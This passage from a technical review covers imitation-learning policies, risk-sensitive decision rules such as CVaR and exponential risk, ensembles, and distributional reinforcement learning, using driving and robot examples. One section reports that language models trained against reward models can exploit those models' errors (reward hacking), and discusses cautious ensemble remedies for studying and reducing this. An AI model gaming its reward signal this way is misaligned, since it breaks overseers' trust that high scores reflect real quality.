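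Pan and colleagues also accept that averaging happens with some data. In their illustration of an expert who behaves in two ways in the same state, the regression policy collapses to the middle and the generative policy learns both behaviours. They leave open how often this occurs when a single policy learns many tasks. Their results on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, give a hint. After training on all 130 tasks, regression succeeded 78.0 per cent of the time on the hardest of four task groups, and flow succeeded 81.6 per cent of the time. The difference was also less than 5 points on the other three groups.

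### Advantages that have nothing to do with two peaks

If the demonstrations rarely conflict, the advantage of flow policies on precise tasks needs another explanation. Pan and colleagues built a simpler policy that makes two predictions. It predicts an action from the observation, multiplies it by 0.9, and uses the result as an input to a second prediction. During training, that input is instead 0.9 times the expert's action plus 0.1 times noise. Both predictions use squared loss, and the policy acts without randomness. It nearly matched flow across the benchmarks and scored 82.2 per cent on the hardest LIBERO group. Adding only the noise did not improve on regression, and adding only the second prediction made the results worse.

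A robot can get most of the benefit of a flow policy without learning a distribution. But a second prediction can undo averaging. When 60 per cent of experts pass the obstacle on the left, the first prediction is -0.4. An ideal second prediction would move this almost exactly to -2, since a value left of centre is much more likely to be a noisy version of -2 than of +2. A real network might not do this, because it has hardly any training examples between the two values. Still, the success of the two-step policy doesn't prove that avoiding averages is unimportant. In one of Pan and colleagues' own illustrations, flow policies with more steps went round the side of the T-shaped block instead of colliding with it.

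Pan and colleagues favor the explanation that repeated prediction keeps actions plausible in unfamiliar situations. Regression, flow and two-step policies had similar errors on recordings not used in training, but after small disturbances, the regression policy's actions strayed further from anything experts did in similar states. The researchers say they don't know why.

Unfamiliar situations matter because a robot's small errors change what it observes next. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. This can happen to any smooth policy without randomness that learns only from recordings, in some systems where disturbances die out exponentially fast both when nobody steers and when the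 expert does. The guaranteed growth is 5 per cent per step, up to a ceiling. Below that ceiling, an error grows about 130-fold over 100 steps and about 17,000-fold over 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. A learner could keep both stable by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. If it does imitate, its small errors grow in one of the systems. Which system is real is uncertain, but each expert has only one action for each state, so the demonstrations don't contain two different actions to average.

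In a simulation of such a system, a regression policy drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it carried out action chunks, short sequences of four or eight actions predicted together. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed this system as a worst case, and they also proved that plain behaviour cloning works well if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. Still, given this result, we can't conclude that demonstrations had two peaks just because a diffusion policy beat a regression policy.

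### Diffusion policies that lose one side

Pan and colleagues inferred the absence of two peaks partly from the actions of trained flow policies. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a generative policy can lose a peak that is present in its data. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a version of Push-T in which the block starts 180 degrees from its target, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. The researchers added a mirror image of every demonstration and balanced the two directions in each training batch.

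They trained ten diffusion policies on these data and ran each 50 times. On average, 97.6 per cent of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way. The preferred direction varied from one policy to the next, so the preference didn't come from the shape of the task.

The diffusion method itself does not cause the problem. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the ideal noise-removing function directly from the demonstrations, and it produced both directions about equally often. From the same 256 noise values, the ideal function's actions matched 174 different demonstrated sequences, while the trained networks' actions matched fewer than three on average.

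They trace the loss to averaging inside the network. Training pairs each action with random noise, so clockwise and anticlockwise actions overlap when the noise is strong, and minimising squared error then favours a prediction between them. As the noise decreases, the prediction has to split steeply into two, as in the obstacle example. At the point where the directions separate, the trained networks' response was only 5.6 per cent as large as the ideal one. When the response is this weak, a small accidental bias towards one side can send nearly all the noise values to that side.

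Their remedy changes only how actions are paired with noise values. Within each batch, an algorithm chooses the pairs that minimize the total distance between actions and noise values. Clockwise actions then tend to be paired with noise from one region and anticlockwise actions with noise from another. The table shows how often the policies used the less common of two options and how well they performed.

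| Task | Less common option, ordinary training | Less common option, matched noise | Performance, ordinary training | Performance, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Real humanoid, fruit to plate | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Real humanoid, can to bin | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

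Performance is the success rate, except in Push-T, where it measures how much of the target the block covers. Keeping both options did not improve success on these tasks and sometimes reduced it. In a simulated task with four options, matching restored one that the ordinary policy never used, but the robot succeeded in only 40 per cent of its attempts to use that option. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra options would help if an obstacle blocked the preferred one, but they tested only situations where every option was open.

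A diffusion policy that loses one of the two modes follows the other, as a mode-seeking policy would, instead of driving into the middle. Which mode it keeps depends on chance in training. This is harmless in these tasks because both options are equally good.

### Counting the peaks in demonstrations

A trained policy is an unreliable guide to its data, so it is better to examine the recordings directly. Datres and colleagues took 1,000 states from each of several datasets and, for each state, looked up similar states in other demonstrations of the same task. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to these states and the actions that followed, then counted the separate peaks in the distribution of actions for the original state, ignoring any with less than 2.5 per cent of the probability. On artificial data with 2, 4, 16 and 16 known routes, they counted an average of 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and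 15.92 peaks.

| Dataset | Average peaks, next 10 actions | Average peaks, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Block pushing in either order | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Grasping tissue on either side | 1.47 | 2.27 |

All of these except the tissue data are simulated benchmarks, and researchers had used several of them to demonstrate policies with multiple peaks. Their averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.23 when Datres and colleagues changed how similar two states had to be. The LIBERO result also suggests that the two clusters *E0* imposed on every state there were usually parts of a single peak.

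Zhang and colleagues had to add mirrored recordings and a symmetrical starting position to create a balanced choice in Push-T, which supports Pan and colleagues' conclusion about the original demonstrations.

Even when the average is close to 1, a few states can still offer a real choice between actions. Because every state has at least one peak, an average of 1.07 means that at most 7 per cent of states have two or more. Datres and colleagues suggest that such states may be concentrated at the start of a task or where routes divide. A car approaching an obstacle is in such a state, and a single bad action there is enough to cause a crash.

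### What happens when the choice is real

Datres and colleagues also trained policies on four simulated navigation tasks, each with a known number of answers. The policy received one picture at the start, had to output a complete path of 60 points, and could not correct it on the way. Every demonstration started from the same situation, so the conflicting paths shared an input.

The regression policy failed every time on all four tasks. A flow policy succeeded 94 per cent of the time with two routes and 91 per cent with four, but only 44 and 49 per cent on the two tasks with 16. Many of its paths fell between neighbouring routes and hit the obstacles there. Missed routes were not the main problem, because the policy found nearly all 16. When the researchers moved the policy's noise input gradually from a value that produced one route to a value that produced another, roughly half of the values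 in between produced invalid paths.

Latent-variable policies, another type of generative policy, fail differently. During training, the policy compresses the expert's action into a short code and learns to reconstruct the action from the code and the observation. When it acts, it draws a code at random. A penalty keeps the training codes similar to the random ones, but if the penalty is too strong, the codes carry no information about the action and the policy averages. With two routes, the success rate was 97 per cent at a penalty weight of 0.01, 17 per cent at 0.31 and zero at 0.62 and above. With four routes, it was already zero at 0.04. Datres and colleagues point out that ACT, a widely used policy of this type, has a default weight of 10, and they think it is likely to produce only one peak. The threshold depends on the task and the scale of the other loss terms, so their figures do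 not carry over directly to other robots.

Their test on a real surgical robot shows the harm most clearly. The robot had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on one side or the other of a delicate area, which could represent a tumour. The researchers recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and ran every policy 20 times. The regression policy entered the delicate area in all 20 trials, while the flow policy succeeded in 19. One latent-variable policy grasped on only one side and still succeeded in 17, so covering both sides was not necessary.

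The robot made a new prediction after every two actions in these trials, but predicting this often did not prevent the regression policy from failing. Frequent correction helps if a small deviation to one side makes that side the obvious choice at the next step, but a policy that moves straight down the middle may keep receiving observations as ambiguous as the first.

The surgical robot observed only four numbers, the position of the instrument's tip and the state of its gripper. With so few measurements, demonstrations that go different ways can easily share an observation, as Pan and colleagues' account predicts. Longer action chunks can have a similar effect. The number of peaks in the tissue data rose from 1.47 for the next 10 actions to 2.27 for the next 30, probably because the two routes begin similarly and separate later.

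At most moments in the standard benchmarks, therefore, two distant actions are not both probable at the same observation, but they are in tasks where demonstrators start from the same position with an even choice. This is most likely when observations are coarse, when the policy plans far ahead, or when the input omits whatever made the experts choose one side. Larger datasets could make it more common, since more demonstrations mean more near-identical observations, but Datres and colleagues leave open whether large collections of real robot data have more peaks than the simulated ones. Until someone measures this, engineers can count the peaks in their own recordings before deciding that regression is safe, though the count will not show whether both actions are acceptable or only one is right.

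## Rules that weigh bad outcomes more heavily

Minimising expected true cost led the car to brake for the pedestrian, but this rule doesn't account for how the outcomes are spread. Several other rules give more weight to bad outcomes.

Suppose a car can pass a stopped van or brake behind it. If it passes, it hits an oncoming car with probability 0.05, for a loss of 100, and otherwise there is no loss. Braking always has a loss of 6. Passing has an expected loss of 5, so minimising expected loss means passing, but only by a margin of 1.

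### Exponential risk

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, minimised the expected exponential of a cost instead of the expected cost itself. Whittle (1981) generalised the approach, with a single number to measure the degree of risk aversion. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023) give the rule in a form that keeps the result on the scale of the costs:

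(1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)]

Here C is the true cost and θ is a positive number. The exponential makes large costs count disproportionately, and the logarithm then reverses the exponential, so a guaranteed cost of 6 still scores 6. Economists call the result the entropic risk.

The score for passing is (1/θ) ln(0.95 + 0.05e^(100θ)), which is 5.2 at θ = 0.001 and 8.2 at θ = 0.01. It reaches 6 when θ is about 0.00375, and above that value the car brakes. The score approaches the expected cost of 5 as θ approaches zero, and 100 as θ grows without limit. The threshold for θ depends on the unit of cost, so counting the same costs in pence instead of pounds divides it by 100.

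For small θ, the score is roughly the expected cost plus θ/2 times the variance. The variance of passing is 475, so this approximation puts the switch at 0.0042, close to the exact value. The approximation is badly wrong for larger θ. Once θ exceeds 0.4, it gives a 5 per cent chance of a collision a score above 100, which makes it worse than a certain collision. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) proposed axioms that a robot's risk measure should satisfy to count as rational, and discussed the pitfalls of commonly used measures.

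Jacobson also found that exponential risk makes the best action depend on the amount of noise. In an example from the notes, an object is a distance x from its proper place. Someone pushes it a distance u, and then random noise shifts it. The cost is u²/2 plus half the square of the distance that remains. Minimising expected cost means pushing the object halfway, however strong the noise. With noise of variance 1, the exponential rule gives u = x/(2 − θ), which is two thirds of the distance at θ = 0.5 and nearly all of it as θ approaches 1. When θ is 1 or more, the expected exponential is infinite for every push, so the rule can't rank them. The notes call this "neurotic breakdown", although they place it at θ = 2 for these numbers. It can't happen in the example of the car at the van, because no outcome there has a cost above 100.

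### CVaR

CVaR comes from finance and insurance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made it practical to minimise by showing that the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes equals the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / q

The CVaR of passing over the worst tenth of outcomes is 50. The minimum is at t = 0, which gives 0 + 5/0.1 = 50, while t = 10 gives 55 and t = -1 gives 59. The worst tenth contains all the collisions, which make up 5 per cent of all outcomes, and an equal share of clean passes. Braking has a CVaR of 6, so the car brakes.

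The formula lets a computer search for the best action and the best t together, without first working out where the tail begins. If the cost is convex and the actions form a convex set, any local minimum the search finds is also a global one, but driving round an obstacle meets neither condition.

Rockafellar and Uryasev contrasted CVaR with an older measure, value at risk, which is the lowest level that the loss stays at or below with a stated probability. Value at risk ignores how large the losses above that level are. At 90 per cent, it is 0 for passing and 6 for braking, so a driver who minimised it would pass.

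Their 1999 derivation assumed that costs vary continuously, which isn't true in the van example. There, averaging only the costs above the threshold of 0 would give 100, while also including the costs equal to the threshold would give 5. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete outcomes, where the tail may include only part of the probability of a single cost.

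### Probability limits and the worst case

Engineers can also limit the probability of a disaster directly, which they call a chance constraint. The agent minimises E[C] among the actions for which

P(disaster) ≤ δ

With a limit of 1 per cent, the car is not allowed to pass, so it brakes. It would brake even if braking had a cost of 90. With a limit of 10 per cent, both actions are allowed, and the car passes because passing has the lower expected cost. If every action exceeds the limit, the rule excludes them all and the car needs a fallback.

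Under worst-case choice, the agent takes the action a that minimises

max over s of C(a, s)

where s ranges over the possible states of the world. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trace the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of 1939. The worst result of passing is 100 and the worst result of braking is 6, so the car brakes.

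| Rule | Passing | Braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5 | 6 | Pass |
| Exponential risk, θ = 0.001 | 5.2 | 6 | Pass |
| Exponential risk, θ = 0.01 | 8.2 | 6 | Brake |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 50 | 6 | Brake |
| Collision probability at most 10% | Allowed | Allowed | Pass |
| Collision probability at most 1% | Not allowed | Allowed | Brake |
| Worst case | 100 | 6 | Brake |

Exponential risk and CVaR both range from expected cost to the worst case, exponential risk as θ rises and CVaR as the tail shrinks. If the car can safely pass an obstacle on either side, both passes are certain to have zero cost, so either is acceptable under every rule in the table.

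### Caution applied to distance

These rules do not help if the agent applies them to the wrong quantity. In the obstacle example, 60 per cent of experts pass at -2 metres and 40 per cent at +2. Suppose engineers make a regression policy cautious by minimising its worst-case squared distance from the expert's action. This worst-case value is 16 at -2 and 5.76 at the mean, -0.4. It is lowest at 0, where it is 4, so the rule moves the car from -0.4 to the exact centre of the obstacle.

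CVaR over the worst tenth gives the same result, because at any offset left of centre the tail consists entirely of experts who went right. Exponential risk moves the car part of the way, to -0.22 at θ = 0.1 and -0.05 at θ = 1. A probability limit does no better. If "disaster" means missing the expert's action by more than 2.5 metres, passing at -2 counts as a disaster 40 per cent of the time, while passing anywhere between -0.5 and +0.5 never does.

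When loss is measured by distance, these rules favor the middle because they give more weight to a large miss on either side, and the largest possible miss is smallest there. When the true loss is used instead, all these rules steer the car past the obstacle.

### Disagreement between models

In the van example, the probability of a collision was known to be 0.05. Often an agent is also unsure which model of the world is correct, and engineers can apply the same rules to a set of models. Filos and colleagues did this for driving. They trained several neural networks, called an ensemble, each on a different random resampling of recordings from a simulator's autopilot. Each network learned how likely the autopilot was to follow any given path. The networks tend to agree on familiar roads and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

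The car chose a path by scoring each candidate's log-likelihood under every network, combining the scores, and adding a term for progress towards the destination. One version averaged the scores and another took the lowest. The researchers compared these with a single network and an optimistic version that took the highest score. All the training data came from one simulated town, and the tests used kinds of road that the town lacked. The table shows the percentage of trips the car completed without an infraction.

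| Rule | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Highest score | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Lowest score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

Using several networks helped in every test, unless the car relied on the most optimistic one. Averaging and worst-case choice differed little. Each did better in two of the four tests, and the standard errors ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points. On real recordings from Boston, the worst-case version predicted drivers' paths slightly more accurately, with an average error of 3.29 metres against 3.39 for averaging. Most of the gain therefore came from using several networks, and these results give little reason to prefer the worst case to the average.

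This method scores an action by its likelihood, not by how bad its outcome would be, so the problem with distance can return. Suppose one network predicts that experts will be at about -2 metres and another at about +2, with bell curves of equal width. Scoring by log-likelihood is then equivalent to scoring by squared distance, so both the average and the worst-case score are highest at 0, on the obstacle. Filos and colleagues used networks that can represent several peaks, and a network that recognised the obstacle would give the middle a low likelihood. But the method is meant for scenes where the networks may recognise very little.

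*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates uncertainty about the model from randomness in outcomes. Its method takes the expected reward within each model and applies the risk measure only across models. Suppose two equally probable models put the chance of a collision at the van at 0 and 10 per cent, so the expected losses from passing are 0 and 10. The worst tenth of models gives 10, so the car brakes. If both models put the chance at 5 per cent, the risk measure gives 5 and the car passes, although the overall chance of a collision is 5 per cent in both cases. This is sensible if the agent should guard against errors in its models but can accept a known risk.

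Ensembles require engineers to train several networks, a drawback that *Mimir* (2025) notes for driving. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead draws 128 paths from a single diffusion model and uses the spread of their speeds in planning. This raised the driving score on one benchmark by 1.7 per cent. However, the paths may also vary because experts drove in several acceptable ways, which is no reason for caution.

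### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent may know what its actions will do and still not know what its designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. A reward function gives each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. Alice doesn't think of lava, so the number her function gives it may not reflect what she wants, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through it.

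Their robot treats the written function as evidence about the true one. The evidence rests on an assumption about Alice:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(βV)

V is the average true reward a robot would earn by following the written function in the environments Alice had in mind. β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Alice's environments contained no lava, so candidate true functions that differ only in how they treat lava fit her choice equally well. The robot therefore learns a good deal about the reward for grass but nothing about the reward for lava.

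This uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises expected reward. Suppose crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth -10 or +10, and going round is worth -2. Crossing has an expected value of 0, which is higher than -2, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled possible reward functions and chose the path with the best worst-case reward. The worst case is -10 for crossing and -2 for going round, so the robot goes round.

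They tested the method in a grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava made up 5 per cent of the test maps. When the robot could identify each terrain directly, the cautious version reliably avoided the lava. In another test, one sensor read lava as the target and a second read it as grass, and the robot went to the target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw measurements per square, but it still avoided the lava if Alice had fitted her reward to those measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

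When a robot picks the action with the best worst-case reward, adding a constant to one of the possible reward functions can change its choice, even though that function still ranks the actions the same way. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one reward function and 5 under another, while action B is worth 4 and 6. The worst cases are 5 for A and 4 for B, so the robot takes A. If rewards are instead measured relative to B, by subtracting 4 from the first function's values and 6 from the second's, A is worth 6 and -1, B is worth 0 under both, and the robot takes B. Expected reward doesn't have this problem, and A has the higher average both times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point for the worst-case rule. Of the three they tried, typical behaviour in the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They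 also found it more robust to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole path.

Their robot had to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considered, which confined the method to small worlds. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this planning when inferring rewards from demonstrations. Their network learns a distribution over the long-term value of each action, then converts values into rewards in one step, whereas computing values from rewards requires planning. Their method is the first to learn a full distribution over rewards from raw pixels, including in two Atari games. Because the distribution is trained only where there are data, they recommend adding recordings of non-expert behaviour to cover situations that experts avoid.

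The same problem arises when developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for example, uses the lowest estimate in an ensemble.

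*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual ways of combining scores are versions of exponential risk. The combined reward is −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], where β is 1/θ. A very large β gives the average score, and a very small β gives the lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the combined reward is exactly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is a common rule of thumb.

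The rule of thumb fails when the scores have two peaks. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, of which eight rate a suspect answer highly and two rate it poorly. Suppose the eight give it 10 and the two give it 0. At β = 10, the exact formula gives 7.0 and the rule of thumb gives 7.2. At β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 0.8, but the rule of thumb gives -8, far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule of thumb as a default, because an ensemble of three to ten models is too small to estimate much beyond a mean and a variance. They take its success in practice as a sign that the scores from real ensembles usually have one peak.

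Every method that relies on disagreement between models can miss the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which combining scores cautiously substantially reduced the exploitation of reward models, especially when ratings were noisy. But it also reports that models trained with different random seeds can still share errors. If all the models overrate an answer, even the lowest score will be too high.

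### Too much caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as a pot of gold. In the lava example, the square was as likely to be worth +10 as -10. Worst-case choice also ignores how unlikely the bad outcome is, so the car would brake behind the van even if the chance of a collision were one in a billion. It also doesn't reliably pick the action most people would call safe. Suppose braking carries a one-in-a-million chance that a lorry hits the car from behind, an outcome worth -120. Passing now has the less bad worst case, so the car passes and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a collision to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a worse one.

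*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) compared all the rules except exponential risk in simulated driving. A pedestrian at the roadside either ran or walked slowly across. The car had to slow down if the pedestrian ran, but if the pedestrian walked, it had to speed up slightly and pass first, since slowing down would leave it too close to stop when the pedestrian reached its lane. A diffusion model predicted what the pedestrian might do, and the car chose among candidate plans by their costs under samples of those predictions. The scores run from 0 to 100, and a collision that is the car's fault scores 0.

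| Rule | Runner | Slow walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100 | 79.6 |
| CVaR, worst half | 68.3 | 100 | 84.1 |
| Collision probability at most 10% | 71.3 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Collision probability 0 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 83.6 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 |
| Expected cost, mixed predictions | 74.2 | 100 | 87.1 |

Worst-case choice was by far the best rule for the runner and by far the worst for the walker, and it scored lower on average than expected cost. Moderate caution helped, but the best kind depended on the situation. When another car ran a red light, CVaR scored 87.2 and expected cost 79.2, while the two probability limits scored no better than expected cost, apparently because the plans they ruled out already had high expected costs. With more traffic around the pedestrian, CVaR scored slightly below expected cost. On a standard benchmark of ordinary driving,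 all the existing methods scored between 91 and 92, so the choice of rule mattered only in the dangerous situations that Zhao and Soatto built.

Their own method, in the last row, minimises expected cost but changes the predictions. Of every ten predictions, two are ordinary and eight come from a version of the model steered towards collisions with the plan under consideration. With only steered predictions, the average fell to 62.1. The two ordinary predictions kept the car from treating every pedestrian as a threat.

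With CVaR, engineers also have to choose the size of the tail, which can change the action. If the chance of a collision at the van is 0.5 per cent, passing has a CVaR of 5 over the worst tenth of outcomes and 10 over the worst twentieth. The car passes in the first case and brakes in the second, and engineers can't determine the right tail from the road. If the tail is very small, a slightly dangerous pass and a reckless one can have the same CVaR. Over the worst 1 per cent, passing has a CVaR of 100 whether the chance of a collision is 1, 5 or 50 per cent.

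Planners that evaluate an action from sampled outcomes may miss the rare bad outcomes. With a 5 per cent chance of a collision, ten independent samples contain no collision about 60 per cent of the time. When that happens, all these rules, including the worst-case rule, lead the planner to pass.

### Putting the disaster in the cost

A simpler way to be cautious, under expected-utility theory, is to assign disasters a loss that reflects how bad they are and then minimise the expected loss. The car at the van brakes if the loss from a collision is more than 120. On this view, an engineer who sets that loss at 100 but still thinks the car should brake has set it too low, and adding a special rule for risk only hides the mistake.

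The reply is correct for exponential risk, because the rule is itself a case of expected utility, with exp(θC) measuring how bad a cost C is (see the notes). At θ = 0.01, the car makes the same choice as one that minimises expected cost with a collision assigned a cost of 167 and braking kept at 6.

The other rules can't be translated this way. With a fixed penalty for a collision, each extra percentage point of probability adds the same amount to the expected loss. CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes rises by 10 with each point until the probability reaches 10 per cent, then stops rising. A probability limit also changes abruptly, at δ. Defenders of expected utility regard this as a fault in the rules. Their case is strong for a single choice with known losses and probabilities, because it is hard to justify ignoring a rise in the risk of a collision from 20 to 50 per cent. CVaR also causes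 problems when an agent makes several choices in a row.

The case is weaker when the probabilities come from a learned model. Zhao and Soatto argue that prediction models underestimate rare behaviour, such as running into the road, because they have seldom seen it. Their mixed predictions keep the expected-cost rule but are hardly realistic, since they imply that four in five pedestrians move towards a collision. Hahami and colleagues' derivation shows how close this is to a risk rule. Minimising exponential risk is equivalent to minimising expected cost against an imaginary opponent who can raise the probability of bad outcomes but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the van example, with θ = 0.01, the opponent raises the chance of a collision from 5 to 12.5 per cent. Assigning a higher cost to collisions can have the same effect if the model gives them some probability, but no cost, however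 high, will make the car slow down if the model gives a running pedestrian zero probability.

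## Keeping the whole distribution of outcomes

CVaR, probability limits and the other cautious rules depend on the distribution of an action's outcomes, so an agent that has learned only the average outcome of each action can't apply them. Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the whole distribution.

A return distribution describes the total reward that may follow a particular action, with penalties counted as negative rewards. It differs from a distribution over actions, which describes what experts might do, and from a distribution over models, which describes what the agent doesn't know about how the world works.

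The return distribution of each action can distinguish having several right actions from not knowing which action is right. If a car can safely pass a parked lorry on either side, the experts' actions have two peaks, but passing on either side has a certain return of 0. If a pedestrian will step right with probability 60 per cent, the return from passing on the left itself has two peaks, at 0 with probability 60 per cent and at -100 with probability 40 per cent.

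Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the return distribution describes randomness in what happens to the agent, not the agent's uncertainty about its environment. If pedestrians stepped left in some training encounters and right in others, both outcomes appear in the distribution. But an agent that has hardly ever met a pedestrian may wrongly predict one narrow peak.

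### The distributional Bellman equation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The return is the sum of those rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ, the discount, which is at most 1. Standard methods learn Q(x, a), the expected return of taking action a in situation x. They rely on the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the values one step later:

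Q(x, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, X′ the next situation and A′ the next action. The distributional version drops the expectations:

Z(x, a) = R + γ Z(X′, A′)

Z is the random return itself, and the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution.

Suppose a car pulls out to pass a van. One time in five, another car is coming towards it, and the two then crash with probability 0.3. A crash gives a reward of -100, any other outcome gives 0, and there is no discount. The ordinary equation gives a value of -30 once the other car is in view and 0.2 × -30 = -6 at the start. The distributional equation keeps both outcomes, so the return at the start is -100 with probability 0.06 and 0 with probability 0.94. The mean is still -6, but no single pass has that return.

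Bellemare and colleagues show that repeating this update brings any initial guess closer to the true distribution if the policy is fixed and γ is below 1. If the agent also improves its policy as it learns, only the means are guaranteed to converge. Two actions can have the same mean but different distributions, and the agent may keep switching between them. For example, if braking always gives a return of -6, it has the same mean as passing but a different distribution.

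### The categorical method

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so Bellemare and colleagues chose a fixed set of possible returns and trained a network to output a probability for each. These probabilities can form two separate peaks, as can ALVINN's outputs across its row of steering directions.

Suppose the row has 51 values from -100 to 0, spaced 2 apart. After each step, the agent looks up the network's predictions for the new situation and selects the action with the highest mean return. It multiplies every value in that action's row by γ and adds the reward it received. The shifted values usually fall between the fixed ones, so the method splits each shifted value's probability between the two nearest fixed values, with more going to the nearer. If γ is 1 and the reward is -0.5, the value 0 moves to -0.5, and three quarters of its probability goes to 0 and one quarter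 to -2. Training then moves the network's prediction for the original action towards this new distribution by minimising the KL divergence between them.

Engineers have to choose the ends of the row in advance. Here, any return below -100 counts as -100, so the agent can't tell a crash from one ten times as bad. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues later proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the method converges when it learns from sampled experience.

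### The quantile method

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed this representation by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. Their network outputs a fixed number of returns, all with equal probability. With 50 returns, each represents 2 per cent of the outcomes. Dabney and colleagues showed that the best position for each return is the midpoint of its 2 per cent, so the lowest should sit at the 1 per cent point of the distribution, the next at the 3 per cent point, and so on up to 99 per cent.

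An asymmetric version of absolute loss moves each return to its place. If u is the observed return minus the estimate, the loss for the quantile τ is

τu when u is positive, and (1 − τ)|u| when u is negative

At τ = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute loss, and the best estimate is the median. At τ = 0.05, an estimate that is too high has 19 times the loss of one that is too low by the same amount, so the best estimate is lower, with only 5 per cent of outcomes below it.

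Two of the 50 estimates for passing the van, those for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.07, both start at -50. Six per cent of outcomes lie below -50 and 94 per cent above. Each outcome above an estimate raises it by τ times the step size, and each outcome below lowers it by (1 − τ) times the step size, so on average the estimate moves by (τ − 0.06) times the step size. The estimate for τ = 0.05 therefore drifts down to -100, and the estimate for τ = 0.07 drifts up to 0. After training, the estimates at 1, 3 and 5 per cent are at -100 and the other 47 are at 0.

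| Action | 50 learned returns | Mean | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3 at -100, 47 at 0 | -6 | -60 |
| Brake | 50 at -6 | -6 | -6 |

The worst tenth consists of the five lowest returns, which for passing are three at -100 and two at 0.

The quantile method needs no fixed range, but it can miss rare disasters. If the chance of a crash were 0.5 per cent, all 50 estimates would settle at 0, because the lowest one represents the 1 per cent point. The agent would then treat passing as perfectly safe under any decision rule. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles in their main tests, which lowers the smallest detectable crash probability to about 0.25 per cent, still far too coarse for road accidents.

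### Learning the distribution and acting on the mean

Both methods learn a full distribution and then choose the action with the highest mean. In the example, passing and braking both have a mean of -6, and if braking's were slightly lower, the agent would pass. The crashes at -100 affect the choice only through the mean. Bellemare and colleagues left other ways of using the distribution to future work.

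For a single decision, the agent can switch to comparing the average of each action's five lowest returns. That average is -60 for passing and -6 for braking, so the agent brakes. The switch requires no retraining because the agent already has the returns.

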